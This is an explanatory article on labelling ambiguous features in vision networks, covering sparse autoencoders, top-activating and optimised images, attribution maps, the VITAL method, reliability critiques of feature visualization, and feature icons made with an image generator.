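# Visual summaries for labelling ambiguous neural network features

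## What is a feature, and why is its meaning often unclear?

A feature is one small part of what a neural network computes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, use visual summaries to work out what a feature responds to and to name it. A visual summary is one or more pictures that represent the feature. Many features are hard to name because the images that activate a feature usually have more than one thing in common.

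### Neurons, embeddings and features

A neural network turns its input into numbers in stages called layers. A vision transformer, a standard design for image networks, first cuts an image into a grid of small square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then revises these lists, mixing in information from other patches. The list that represents a patch, a whole image or a piece of text is its embedding. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the image network DINOv2 whose embeddings each have 768 numbers.

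The simplest unit to study is a neuron, a computing element that outputs a single number. This number, called its activation, is high for some inputs and at or near zero for others. Researchers can also treat the activations of 768 neurons as a point in a 768-dimensional space and study any direction in that space, meaning any fixed mixture of neurons.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a feature (a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit) and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the word broadly, but requires that raising or suppressing a feature change the network's behaviour as its supposed meaning suggests. For labelling, a feature is a neuron or a direction in a network's internal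 activity that researchers interpret as one unit. Its activation measures how strongly it is present for a given input.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers look beyond neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mixture of neurons. This works reasonably well when only a few features are present at a time, because the mixtures then rarely interfere with each other.

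A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that takes an embedding $h$ from the first one and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder computes the activations:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(h - b) + b_{enc})$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_{enc}$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The list $z$ usually has many more entries than $h$, but only a handful of them differ from zero for any one embedding. A decoder then rebuilds the embedding:

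$$\hat{h} = Wz + b = b + z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \dots + z_m w_m$$

Each column $w_k$ of the matrix $W$ is the decoder direction of feature $k$, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction in proportion to the activation $z_k$. The activation changes from patch to patch, while the decoder direction stays the same for all images. Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. The simplest method minimises the squared error between $\hat{h}$ and $h$ plus a penalty on the size of the activations. Other versions keep only the largest activations.

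The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 512 neurons in a small language model. Fel and colleagues learned 32,000 features for DINOv2, with about eight active per patch. Their reconstructions captured more than 88 percent of the variance in the embeddings, leaving the rest unexplained by any feature in the dictionary.

SAE training does not reward a feature for matching a human idea. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a large, sparse dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions may be necessary for readable features but does not guarantee them. Finding out what a feature represents is a separate task that follows training.

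### What a label is for

A label is a short description in words of what a feature represents. Labels let a researcher see which features contributed to a network's decision, or watch for a particular feature, without going back to the images each time. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, call a label faithful if the feature is strongly active on images that the label fits, and the label fits the images on which the feature is strongly active. A label is therefore a prediction that researchers can test on images nobody has yet inspected. Bricken and colleagues say an interpretation should also agree with the feature's effect on later stages of the network.

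Labelling a whole dictionary by hand is impractical. At five minutes a feature, one person would need about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to label the 32,000 features of DINOv2. Researchers therefore use an automated labeller, a model that receives evidence about a feature and writes or selects its label. For images, the labeller is usually a model that accepts pictures and answers in text. It looks at the images with the highest activations and describes what they have in common. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) takes this method as its starting point. Similar methods have labelled millions of features in language models.

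The evidence for a feature's meaning can be unclear even when labelling is fast. Ferrando and colleagues had three candidate labels for each of the 7,690 working features in one dictionary. They kept the best label for each feature, then dropped every feature whose best label scored poorly. About 5,000 features remained, so roughly a third had no label that scored well enough.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

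A feature is ambiguous when the available evidence fits two or more different labels. This often happens because properties occur together in the data. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature whose top images show birds with both a white throat and black eyes. The feature could respond to the throat or to the eyes, or it might require both.

Ferrando and colleagues show how a labeller can name the wrong part of a scene. One feature was labelled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its top images. When they instead added the feature inside the network while it processed a blank image and asked the model to describe the image, it described a dense cluster of branches with berries. Birds often sit on branches, and photographers focus on the birds, so the top images for a branch feature can look like pictures of birds. For 125 of the 300 features on which the two methods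 differed most, the top-image label named an animal while the other method's label named the background. Because these 300 were selected for their disagreement, the count is a poor guide to how common the error is in a whole dictionary.

The labeller in that test saw whole photographs with the active regions highlighted. When the researchers covered everything except the active patches, the count was only 23. This makes sense because a bird and a branch occupy different parts of the picture, so seeing where a feature is active helps to tell them apart. Location doesn't help when the possible properties occupy the same pixels. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of features that were active on nearly identical images and regions, although one tracked the presence of a pattern and the other its density. Texture and colour cause the same difficulty.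 Another of their features seemed to concern pale tail feathers, but its top images were almost as consistent with the tail's pose, the tail's prominence or the bird being in flight.

A unit is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, as the neuron for cats and cars does. Every simple label for that neuron is wrong, whereas one of the obvious labels is probably correct for the feature that could mean a white throat or black eyes. A labeller who happened to see only the cats would have no reason to doubt the label "cats". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, attributes polysemanticity mainly to networks having to fit many features into a limited number of neurons, but also mentions other causes, such as correlations in natural data that encourage neurons to share features.

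Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show that a network with too few neurons can learn a neuron that responds to several situations, even without superposition. Their example is a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different prediction. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will tend to produce the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

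SAEs seem to reduce polysemanticity. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In the five layers they tested of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, the best ordinary neuron scored 0.01, while the best features from one type of SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the SAE's size and the layer. These scores are for the best units, not typical ones. Similar images can also make a feature harder to name. The top images for one unit with a score of 0.9 were close-up photographs of koalas. Their similarity is evidence against polysemanticity, but the photographs share the fur, ears, nose and framing, so the labeller has more properties to choose from.

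Some visual properties have no common name. Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that are active all over an image except on the main object. Labelling them "background" would be wrong, because the same background does not activate them once the object is removed, so they coined the name "Elsewhere" concepts. More ordinary features can also lack an exact word. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats its labels as approximate descriptions because the features did not neatly match the named parts of an aircraft.

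In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that features should be expected to have unclear meanings, since machines and people divide up the world differently, and that researchers should invent new words for what they find. They concede that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, but it may be too long to be very useful. Their position paper relies more on argument than measurement.

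*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) compared how well people could recognise groups of images from examples and from written descriptions. Two networks, MoCo and SeLa, had formed the groups without human labels. Participants saw either ten example images or a short description written by a person, then chose which of two new images belonged to the group, so guessing would give 50 percent. For the MoCo groups that matched existing categories least well, participants were correct 89.8 percent of the time with examples and 78.3 percent with descriptions. For the corresponding SeLa groups, they did better with descriptions (84.2 percent) than with examples (71.8 percent). A phrase such as "low quality photo" can identify a shared property that is hard to see in ten photographs. Descriptions from a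 captioning program raised the MoCo figure from 78.3 to 83.7 percent, so part of the shortfall probably came from the wording of the human descriptions rather than from a limit of language.

### Stripes or zebra: an invented example

Suppose that a feature in some image network could mean "stripes" or "zebra". The feature and all the numbers that follow are invented. A labeller starts with no preference, so the odds are 1:1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio:

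$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if "stripes"})}{P(\text{evidence if "zebra"})}$$

The ten images with the highest activations are photographs of zebras. If this result is equally likely under both readings, because zebras are the most boldly striped things in the dataset, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds remain 1:1. Another hundred zebra photographs would not change the odds, however convincing they might look.

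Now the labeller finds a photograph of a striped shirt on which the activation is high. The probability of this was 0.5 if the feature means "stripes", since a stripe detector might miss thin or faded stripes on cloth, and 0.01 if it means "zebra". The ratio is 50, so this one image moves the odds to 50:1 in favour of "stripes".

If the activation on the shirt had been low, the labeller would have learned much less. The two probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.99, and the odds would shift only to about 1:2, slightly in favour of "zebra". The calculation also doesn't protect against a reading that nobody has thought of. For example, a polysemantic feature for zebras and clothing would also be active on the shirt, and the labeller would need a plain shirt or a striped awning to detect it. A visual summary helps to the extent that it includes images for which the rival readings imply different activations.

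### The kinds of visual summary

Top-activating images are the images in a dataset that activate a feature most strongly. An optimised image is one that a program makes by adjusting pixels until the feature's activation is very high. Contrastive images resemble the top-activating ones but barely activate the feature. An icon is the result of adding one feature to a fixed template image. A before-and-after reconstruction turns an embedding back into a picture with and without an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the feature's activation inside the network. A dashboard collects several kinds of evidence about one feature on a single page. For example, the dashboards that Bricken and colleagues published for their language model show text that activates a feature beside the feature's effect on the model's output.

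## What do top-activating and optimised images show, and where do they mislead?

People usually start naming a feature by looking at its top-activating images, because finding them takes only the network and a collection of photographs. These images are real inputs that the feature responds to, but they don't show which of their shared properties causes the response. An optimised image is built from scratch to try to isolate that property, but the network may process it quite differently from a photograph.

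### Making a grid of top-activating images

To make a grid, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network and records the feature's activation at every patch. Each image then has hundreds or thousands of activations, which the researcher must pool into one score before ranking the images. Ferrando and colleagues describe the standard recipe, which in simplified notation is:

$$S(I) = g\big(a_1(I), a_2(I), \dots, a_n(I)\big)$$

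Here $a_j(I)$ is the feature's activation at patch $j$ of image $I$, and the pooling function $g$ is typically the mean. The researcher sorts the images by score and keeps the top $k$; Ferrando and colleagues kept five.

Ranking images by a feature's maximum activation instead of its mean can change which images appear in the grid. In an invented example, two photographs each have 4,096 patches, the number in one of the networks that Ferrando and colleagues studied. In a photograph of a distant bird, the feature's activation is 8 on four patches and zero everywhere else. In a photograph of a lawn, it is 0.05 on every patch. The lawn ranks higher by mean, with 0.05 against about 0.008 (32/4,096), but the bird ranks higher by maximum, with 8 against 0.05. The mean therefore favours textures and other patterns that cover much of the picture or repeat across it, while the maximum favours small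 details but can let a single odd patch put an image at the top.

A researcher can also rank individual patches without pooling. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma divided each photograph into a grid of 49 positions, ranked every position in the test set, and kept the top 50 for each feature along with the full photographs they came from. This resembles ranking by maximum, except that one photograph can supply several patches. One feature was active mostly on rear landing gear and sometimes near the engines, and its examples all came from Boeing 737s. A labeller cannot tell from these examples whether the feature represents landing gear in general or something particular to the 737.

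The last step is to mark where the feature is active. A mask covers every patch where the feature is inactive, while a heatmap leaves the photograph visible and colours it by activation. Ferrando and colleagues tested both with an automated labeller on the image encoder of the model Gemma 3. Labels written from masked images matched the feature's active regions slightly better, with an average overlap of 0.211 against 0.198 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels written from heatmaps did better when used to generate new images, which activated the feature more than a random photograph did about 79 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for labels from masks. This is probably because masks remove the surroundings that make a fragment recognisable, while heatmaps keep them but can lead the labeller to name the wrong object, as with the bird and the branch.

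### Why the marked region may not be the cause

Masks and heatmaps rest on the assumption that a feature is active at the part of the image that activated it. This assumption can fail in a vision transformer because attention moves information between patches. After twenty layers, the embedding at a patch of bare floor can contain information about an object on the far side of the picture, and that object can activate a feature on the floor.

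Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found features like this in a version of CLIP and named one "Despair". In one image, this feature was most active on a patch of background floor, but the evidence for it was a pile of spilled pills elsewhere. The paper also reports that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A mask that kept only the most active patch would have shown the labeller the floor and hidden the pills.

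Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, estimates how much each patch contributed to an activation. It starts from the feature's activation and works backwards through the SAE encoder and the layers of the network, dividing the activation among the inputs to each step until it reaches the image. Researchers call this kind of calculation attribution. If an activation of 10 traced back to 6 from the pills, 3 from the face and 1 from everything else (invented numbers), the pills and face would light up on the resulting map. Han and colleagues call the map the feature's effective receptive field on that image:

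$$\text{ERF}(I) = \{(p, A(p \mid z, I)) : p \in I\}$$

In this formula $A(p \mid z, I)$ is the contribution of patch $p$ to the activation $z$ on image $I$.

The paper's abstract gives the example of a "roaring face" feature that requires eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. A labeller who saw only a highlighted mouth would probably write "open mouth" and expect the feature to respond to a mouth on its own. The paper gives no measurements for this feature, so the example is only an illustration. A poster by Han and colleagues describes a different case involving a roaring animal, in which the mouth probably causes the activation but the activation appears elsewhere.

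Patch insertion tests provide better evidence. Han and colleagues began with a blank image and added patches from the original photograph in the order a method ranked them, most important first. They measured the feature's activation after each addition and plotted it against the fraction of patches inserted. A good ranking restores the activation quickly, which produces a large area under the curve. They compared rankings by attribution with a ranking by activation, which is the ranking a heatmap implies.

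In the plotted layers (9, 16 and 22), attribution restored the activation faster. AttnLRP, a technique designed for networks with attention, was the best of the four attribution methods. Even for features that were active in the expected place, it gave what the paper calls a modest boost. The paper presents these results as curves without numerical areas, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with other work.

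The abstract also states that the method is better at suppressing activations, but the insertion tests do not establish this. The natural test would be to delete patches from the full photograph. In the workshop version of the paper, Han and colleagues explain that they left out the deletion results because every method's first deletions reduced the activation to zero. The published evidence therefore shows that the chosen patches produce much of the activation when placed on a blank background, but not that attribution is better at finding the patches necessary for the activation. A few patches on a blank background are also an unusual input for a network trained on photographs.

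The same group has since softened its wording. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, renamed the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and wrote that their framework offers plausible explanations "rather than claiming formal causal identification". This description is fairer because attribution divides up a calculation the network has already done and does not measure what happens when the image changes.

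Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand to find those whose most active patches did not match the attribution map. They found about 14 at layer 22 and fewer in earlier layers. Before layer 9, the only mismatches were features of the class token, an extra embedding that summarises the whole image. The researchers admit that these judgements are subjective, but the counts suggest that the attribution map marks roughly the right place for most features, even late in the network.

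Masks and heatmaps can't show where a class-token feature is active, because the class token has no position in the image. Attribution can still trace these features to patches. Kim and colleagues traced one class-token feature to green areas all over the scene and named it "Green Image". Gu and colleagues use a related calculation to connect class-token features to patch features, as a step towards editing the image.

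Attribution also helps with some abstract features that do have a position. Kim and colleagues describe a feature at layer 22 whose most active patches seemed to fall in arbitrary places. The attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the numeral 3 on a ball in a third, so they labelled the feature "Three". This label would have been hard to guess from the active patches. The drawback is the extra computation, since each map requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

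### How gradient ascent makes an optimised image

Attribution explains an activation on an existing photograph. An optimised image is new, and a program makes it by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the feature's activation fastest. The network itself stays fixed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave the classic account of the method. Starting from random noise $x_0$, each step is:

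$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x \big[a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big]$$

The feature's activation on the current image is $a(x_t)$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The term $R$ penalises unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The main advantage of optimisation for an ambiguous feature is that it does not favour properties that merely accompany the one the feature responds to. If a feature responds to branches, adding a bird to the image does not increase the activation, however often birds and branches appear together in photographs. Olah and colleagues make this argument, saying that optimisation separates the causes of a network's behaviour from things that only correlate with them.

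Without the penalty or some other constraint, the result is usually a set of fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the feature strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. Such constraints are called regularisation, and Olah and colleagues sort them into three families. Frequency penalties count differences between neighbouring pixels against the image, or blur it at each step, but they also discourage real edges. Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the feature after these changes can build up. Learned priors restrict the search to images that a separate generative model considers realistic. They give the most lifelike pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generative model.

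Olah and colleagues also represented the image as a set of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier representation) and scaled the waves so that fine detail no longer dominated the early steps. They optimised each image for 2,560 steps, randomly shifting it by up to 16 pixels and rotating it by up to 5 degrees.

Weakly regularised images avoid misleading correlations but have little to do with real inputs, and strengthening the regularisation makes them more realistic at the risk of reintroducing those correlations. Top-activating photographs are the extreme case, since they are completely realistic and contain all the correlations in the dataset.

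A single optimised image can also show just one of several things that activate a feature. Olah and colleagues therefore optimised several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. One neuron's images showed several kinds of ball, while another's showed cats, foxes and cars, a sign that the second neuron is polysemantic. However, the added term sometimes introduces unrelated details, such as eyes. Photographs provide variety more naturally and let researchers examine moderate activations as well as extreme ones.

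### What VITAL changes

Methods from this period tend to produce repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on larger and more recent networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses this by adjusting an image until the activations it causes inside the network are distributed like those caused by real reference images, instead of pushing the feature's activation as high as possible. For a neuron inside the network, the reference images are the 50 cropped patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

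VITAL compares the distributions by sorting the activations in each image and pairing them by rank. For example, one channel (one type of neuron repeated across the picture) might have activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 at three positions in the generated image, and 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 in the reference image. Sorting pairs 0.9 with 0.8, 0.4 with 0.3 and 0.1 with 0.2. The mean squared difference is 0.01, and the program changes the pixels to reduce it. An image with forty eyes scores badly because a channel that detects eyes would have far more high values than it has for any real animal. The comparison ignores where each value occurs, which may be why some VITAL images have the right parts in an unrealistic arrangement.

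Matching distributions alone would also copy the background. If most photographs that activate a beak neuron contain grass, the generated image would contain grass too. VITAL multiplies each activation by an attribution score for the target neuron, so activations that don't influence the neuron contribute little.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three other methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier: the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*, MACO and DeepInversion. MACO later refined the Fourier method by fixing the strength of each frequency at its typical value in natural images. DeepInversion uses summary statistics of the network's activations and works only for whole classes. The class results are the percentage of generated images that a classifier assigned to the intended class. The results for inner neurons cover 90 neurons and come from the supplement to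 *VITAL*.

| Images | Correct class according to ResNet50 | Correct class according to CLIP | Score for inner neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 0.307 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 0.256 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 0.556 |

The CLIP column is the more informative of the two for classes, because CLIP was not used to make the images. ResNet50 classified DeepInversion's images correctly every time, but CLIP usually did not, whereas CLIP's accuracy on VITAL's images was close to its accuracy on real photographs. The score for inner neurons is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more strongly than one of the 50 real images that activate it most. VITAL's score of 0.556 means that its images do so slightly more than half the time.

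In a study with 58 participants, people also rated VITAL's images higher than those of the other methods, and their own descriptions of its class images came closer to the correct class name. The gains are less certain for the inner neurons that matter most for feature labelling, since the supplement reports that participants had low confidence in the ResNet50 images for inner neurons.

VITAL takes its target from the top-activating images, so its pictures may be ambiguous in the same way. If all 50 reference patches for a "stripes" feature show zebras, the generated picture could easily look like a zebra. The attribution scores should help, but only to the extent that they separate the stripes from the rest of the animal. The participants who judged inner neurons rated how well each picture matched the neuron's real top images, so a picture that reproduced a misleading correlation could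 still score well.

In the supplement, corrupting some of the reference images reduced the share of class images that CLIP recognised from 66.6 percent to 47.3 percent at the heaviest setting. ResNet50 still classified 99.9 percent of the images correctly, so a check that relied on the network under study would not have detected the damage.

VITAL takes two to three minutes per inner neuron. At that rate, a dictionary of 32,000 features like the one for DINOv2 would take about 1,070 to 1,600 hours of computing, although the work could be split across many machines.

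### The reliability critique

Even a clear, recognisable picture may be a poor guide to how a network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* using Inception-V1, the network that Olah and colleagues had used. They chose last-layer units because each corresponds to a known class, so there is no doubt about what the picture should show.

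They reasoned that a good picture of a cat should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat on its way through the network. At each layer they measured the correlation between the activations caused by two images, and they did this for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with an optimised image of the same class. They then rescaled the results, which amounts to:

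$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{optimised}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Each $s$ is the average correlation for one kind of pair. A score of 1 means that optimised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that optimised images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of an unrelated class do.

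The score rose only in the last third of the network. Through the first two thirds it stayed near 0, meaning that in those layers an optimised cat resembled a photographed cat no more than a photographed pizza did. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can show the right object with unusual colours or edges. But the mismatch extended to layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects, where it is less likely to be harmless.

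This result concerns one network and one style of optimised image, and newer methods might do better. Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL's pictures of dog breeds with real photographs near the end of ResNet50, and the pictures fell among photographs of the same breeds. However, the older images also became more similar to photographs in the late layers of Inception-V1, so agreement near the end of a network is weak evidence about the middle. A high score would also be less impressive for VITAL than for a method with a different objective, because VITAL is designed to match activations in several layers.

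The two groups also disagree about how strongly optimised images activate their targets. Geirhos and colleagues observed much larger activations for optimised images than for natural ones in a layer of ResNet-50. In the VITAL supplement, the Fourier and MACO images of 90 neurons activated those neurons less, on average, than the 50 strongest real images did. The layers and optimisation settings differed, and either could explain the conflict. A researcher can easily check any particular feature by measuring its activation on the finished image.

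Geirhos and colleagues also proved that optimised images have a limit that better pictures cannot remove. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every possible image. An ideal optimisation method would find the images with the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. They asked whether someone could use this information to predict the activation on a new image.

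One simple strategy is to guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations every time. The error can then never exceed half the range. The theorem states that no other strategy can guarantee anything better. For any method $D$ of turning the information into predictions, and any feature $f$, there is another feature $f'$ with exactly the same extreme images and activations for which:

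$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A "stripes" feature and a "zebra" feature could both have an activation of 1 on the same picture of a zebra and 0 on the same blank image, but activations of 0.9 and 0.1, respectively, on a striped shirt. Someone who knows only the activations on the zebra and the blank image has the same information about both features, so they must make the same prediction for the shirt. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 for both features, and any other guess is worse for one of them.

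The result holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions, such as those that only increase as their inputs increase. A second theorem shows that the extremes cannot guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees become possible only with strong extra knowledge about $f$, such as knowing that it is a straight line with a single input, in which case two points determine it.

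These theorems concern the worst case, so although they rule out a guarantee, optimised images may still be informative about the networks people actually train. Similar reasoning applies to a grid of top-activating photographs, since a few very high activations do not determine the activations on other images either.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its behaviour on ordinary photographs barely changes.

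### Optimised images as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still advise using optimised images to explore what a feature might represent, but not to confirm it, and always combining them with other evidence such as real images from a dataset. Olah and colleagues had already written that feature visualization alone would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

In one of their own examples, an optimised image for a neuron contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several different images, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly supported the new reading. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which "top of a dog's head" could not explain. Without the optimised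 images, the researchers might have dismissed the spoon as an oddity.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly treats the features that SAEs find as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments. On this view, an optimised image can be useful even if the network processes it strangely, provided it leads the researcher to a photograph worth checking. For the invented stripes feature, an optimised image of stripes with no animal would be a good reason to check the striped shirt. A later section covers how well people predict activations from optimised images compared with natural ones.

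## What is a feature icon, and how is one made?

A feature icon is the picture that an image generator produces after someone adds the feature to the embedding of a fixed template image. It is an output, whereas top-activating images and optimised images are inputs that activate the feature. Daujotas introduced the method in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024) under the name "feature expression icon". A viewer looks for the difference between the icon and the template. In the post's examples, one feature turned the subject into an American robin, another showed the subject being held, and a third produced three of something.

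Like optimised images, icons could separate a feature from the properties that usually accompany it in photographs, because the template does not contain those properties. Whether this works depends on the generator and on how strongly the feature is added.

### Turning an embedding into a picture

CLIP turns a picture into an embedding but cannot do the reverse. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, a diffusion model, to turn embeddings back into pictures. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the embedding. Different starting noise gives different pictures from the same embedding. Ramesh and colleagues used these differences to study CLIP, reasoning that the embedding contains whatever stays the same across the pictures and lacks whatever varies.

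Daujotas used Kandinsky 2.2, an openly available generator that also accepts CLIP embeddings. *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version. In that version, the embedding guides a diffusion network that works on a compressed picture, and another network then expands the result into pixels.

The features came from an SAE that Daujotas trained on the CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard research dataset. The SAE had 163,840 features, but only about 58,000 (35 percent) were active on at least one photograph. Each photograph had a single embedding of 1,280 numbers for the whole picture, so these icons can show what a feature represents but not where in a photograph it was active.

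### The recipe

Daujotas's procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the template's embedding with CLIP and its activations with the SAE's encoder.
2. Set the chosen feature's activation to 7.5 times its maximum in the dataset, and leave the other activations alone.
3. Run the SAE's decoder on the changed activations.
4. Add back the part of the template's embedding that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
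5. Give the result to Kandinsky 2.2 and compare the picture with the template.

The fourth step is there because the SAE captured only 88 percent of the variance in the embeddings, and pictures generated from its reconstructions looked worse.

Because the decoder is linear, the procedure reduces to one addition. Let $e$ be the template's embedding and $z$ the list of its activations. The SAE reconstructs the embedding as $Wz + b$, so the missing part is $r = e - (Wz + b)$. Let $z'$ be the same list after the chosen feature's activation changes from $a$ to $a'$. The generator then receives:

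$$e' = Wz' + b + r = e + W(z' - z) = e + (a' - a)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the feature's decoder direction. The other columns of $W$ drop out because $z'$ and $z$ differ in only one entry.

As an invented example, suppose embeddings have only three numbers and the template's is (3, 4, 0). The SAE reconstructs it as (2.8, 4.1, 0.1), so the missing part is (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). The feature's decoder direction is (0, 0, 1). It is inactive on the template, and its maximum activation in the dataset is 2, so the recipe sets it to 7.5 × 2 = 15. The decoder then produces (2.8, 4.1, 15.1), and adding the missing part gives (3, 4, 15). This is the template's embedding plus 15 times the decoder direction, which matches the formula.

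In this example, the template's embedding has a length of 5, so the addition is three times as long. At the feature's maximum natural activation, the result would have been (3, 4, 2), which points about 22 degrees away from the template's embedding, while the icon's embedding points about 72 degrees away.

The formula also shows that errors in the SAE's reconstruction of the template cancel out, leaving the decoder direction. Gu and colleagues rely on the same algebra for their before-and-after reconstructions. The top-activating images, by contrast, depend on the encoder, which computes the activations. Daujotas did not force the encoder and decoder to share directions, so a feature's icon could in principle contradict its top images. When the two agree, as the post reports for many features, that is some evidence for the label.

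Daujotas does not explain the choice of 7.5, but notes that an image typically has many active features with similar meanings, and that raising one of them to a much higher value still works. A small change to one of many similar features would probably be hard to see.

The drawback is that no photograph in the dataset activates the feature nearly as strongly, so the generator receives an embedding unlike its usual inputs. One reader who tried the post's public demo said that adding features tended to push the generator out of its usual range quickly and spoil the results.

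A clean picture does not prove that the embedding was a natural one. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) points out that generators of this kind can produce reasonable pictures from CLIP's text embeddings, even if these lie outside the region that natural images occupy. The quality is lower, though. Ramesh and colleagues measured it with FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). Their generator scored 16.55 with text embeddings and 7.99 with image embeddings that another network had predicted from the captions.

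### What the two ratings measure

Daujotas sampled 200 icons at random, and a human rater judged that 88 percent of them clearly displayed the intended change. Daujotas also used Google's Gemini model to label features automatically, showing it some of each feature's top-activating images together with the template and the icon. A reviewer rated 63 percent of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great.

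The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives a rough idea of how much these figures could vary between samples:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1 - p)}{n}}$$

With $n = 200$, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points for the icons and 3.4 for the labels, which gives 95 percent confidence intervals of about 83 to 93 percent and 56 to 70 percent. These intervals account only for sampling error. A stricter rater might have given quite different figures, and the post reports no results from a second rater.

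The percentages imply that at least about 25 percent of features (88 − 63) had a clear icon but no good label. Gemini labelled one feature "Harmful stereotypes", but a reader said it seemed to represent casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses. A better icon might not have prevented that mistake.

An icon rated "clear" can also leave a feature ambiguous. To judge whether an icon showed the change, the rater needed some idea of what the change should be, and the post does not explain where this idea came from. Someone who had just seen top images of birds on branches could reasonably rate an icon of a bird on a branch as clear, even though it does not show whether the feature represents the bird or the branch.

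We cannot tell from the 63 percent figure how much the icons contributed, because the post reports no labels made without them. Daujotas writes that the icon "helped clarify otherwise confusing or ambiguous features". Daujotas had looked at many features and may well be right, but did not measure the effect. To do so, a researcher could have Gemini label features with and without icons, then ask a reviewer to rate the labels without knowing which were made with icons. With 200 separate features in each group, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Labelling the same features both ways would make the test more sensitive.

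### Icons that do not change

Some icons stayed very close to the template even at 7.5 times the maximum activation. Daujotas reports that their features represented things like text or fine compression artefacts (small blemishes left by file compression), and that changing them tended not to be meaningful. Many of the most active features in this dictionary were of this kind, concerning image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in light or shadow.

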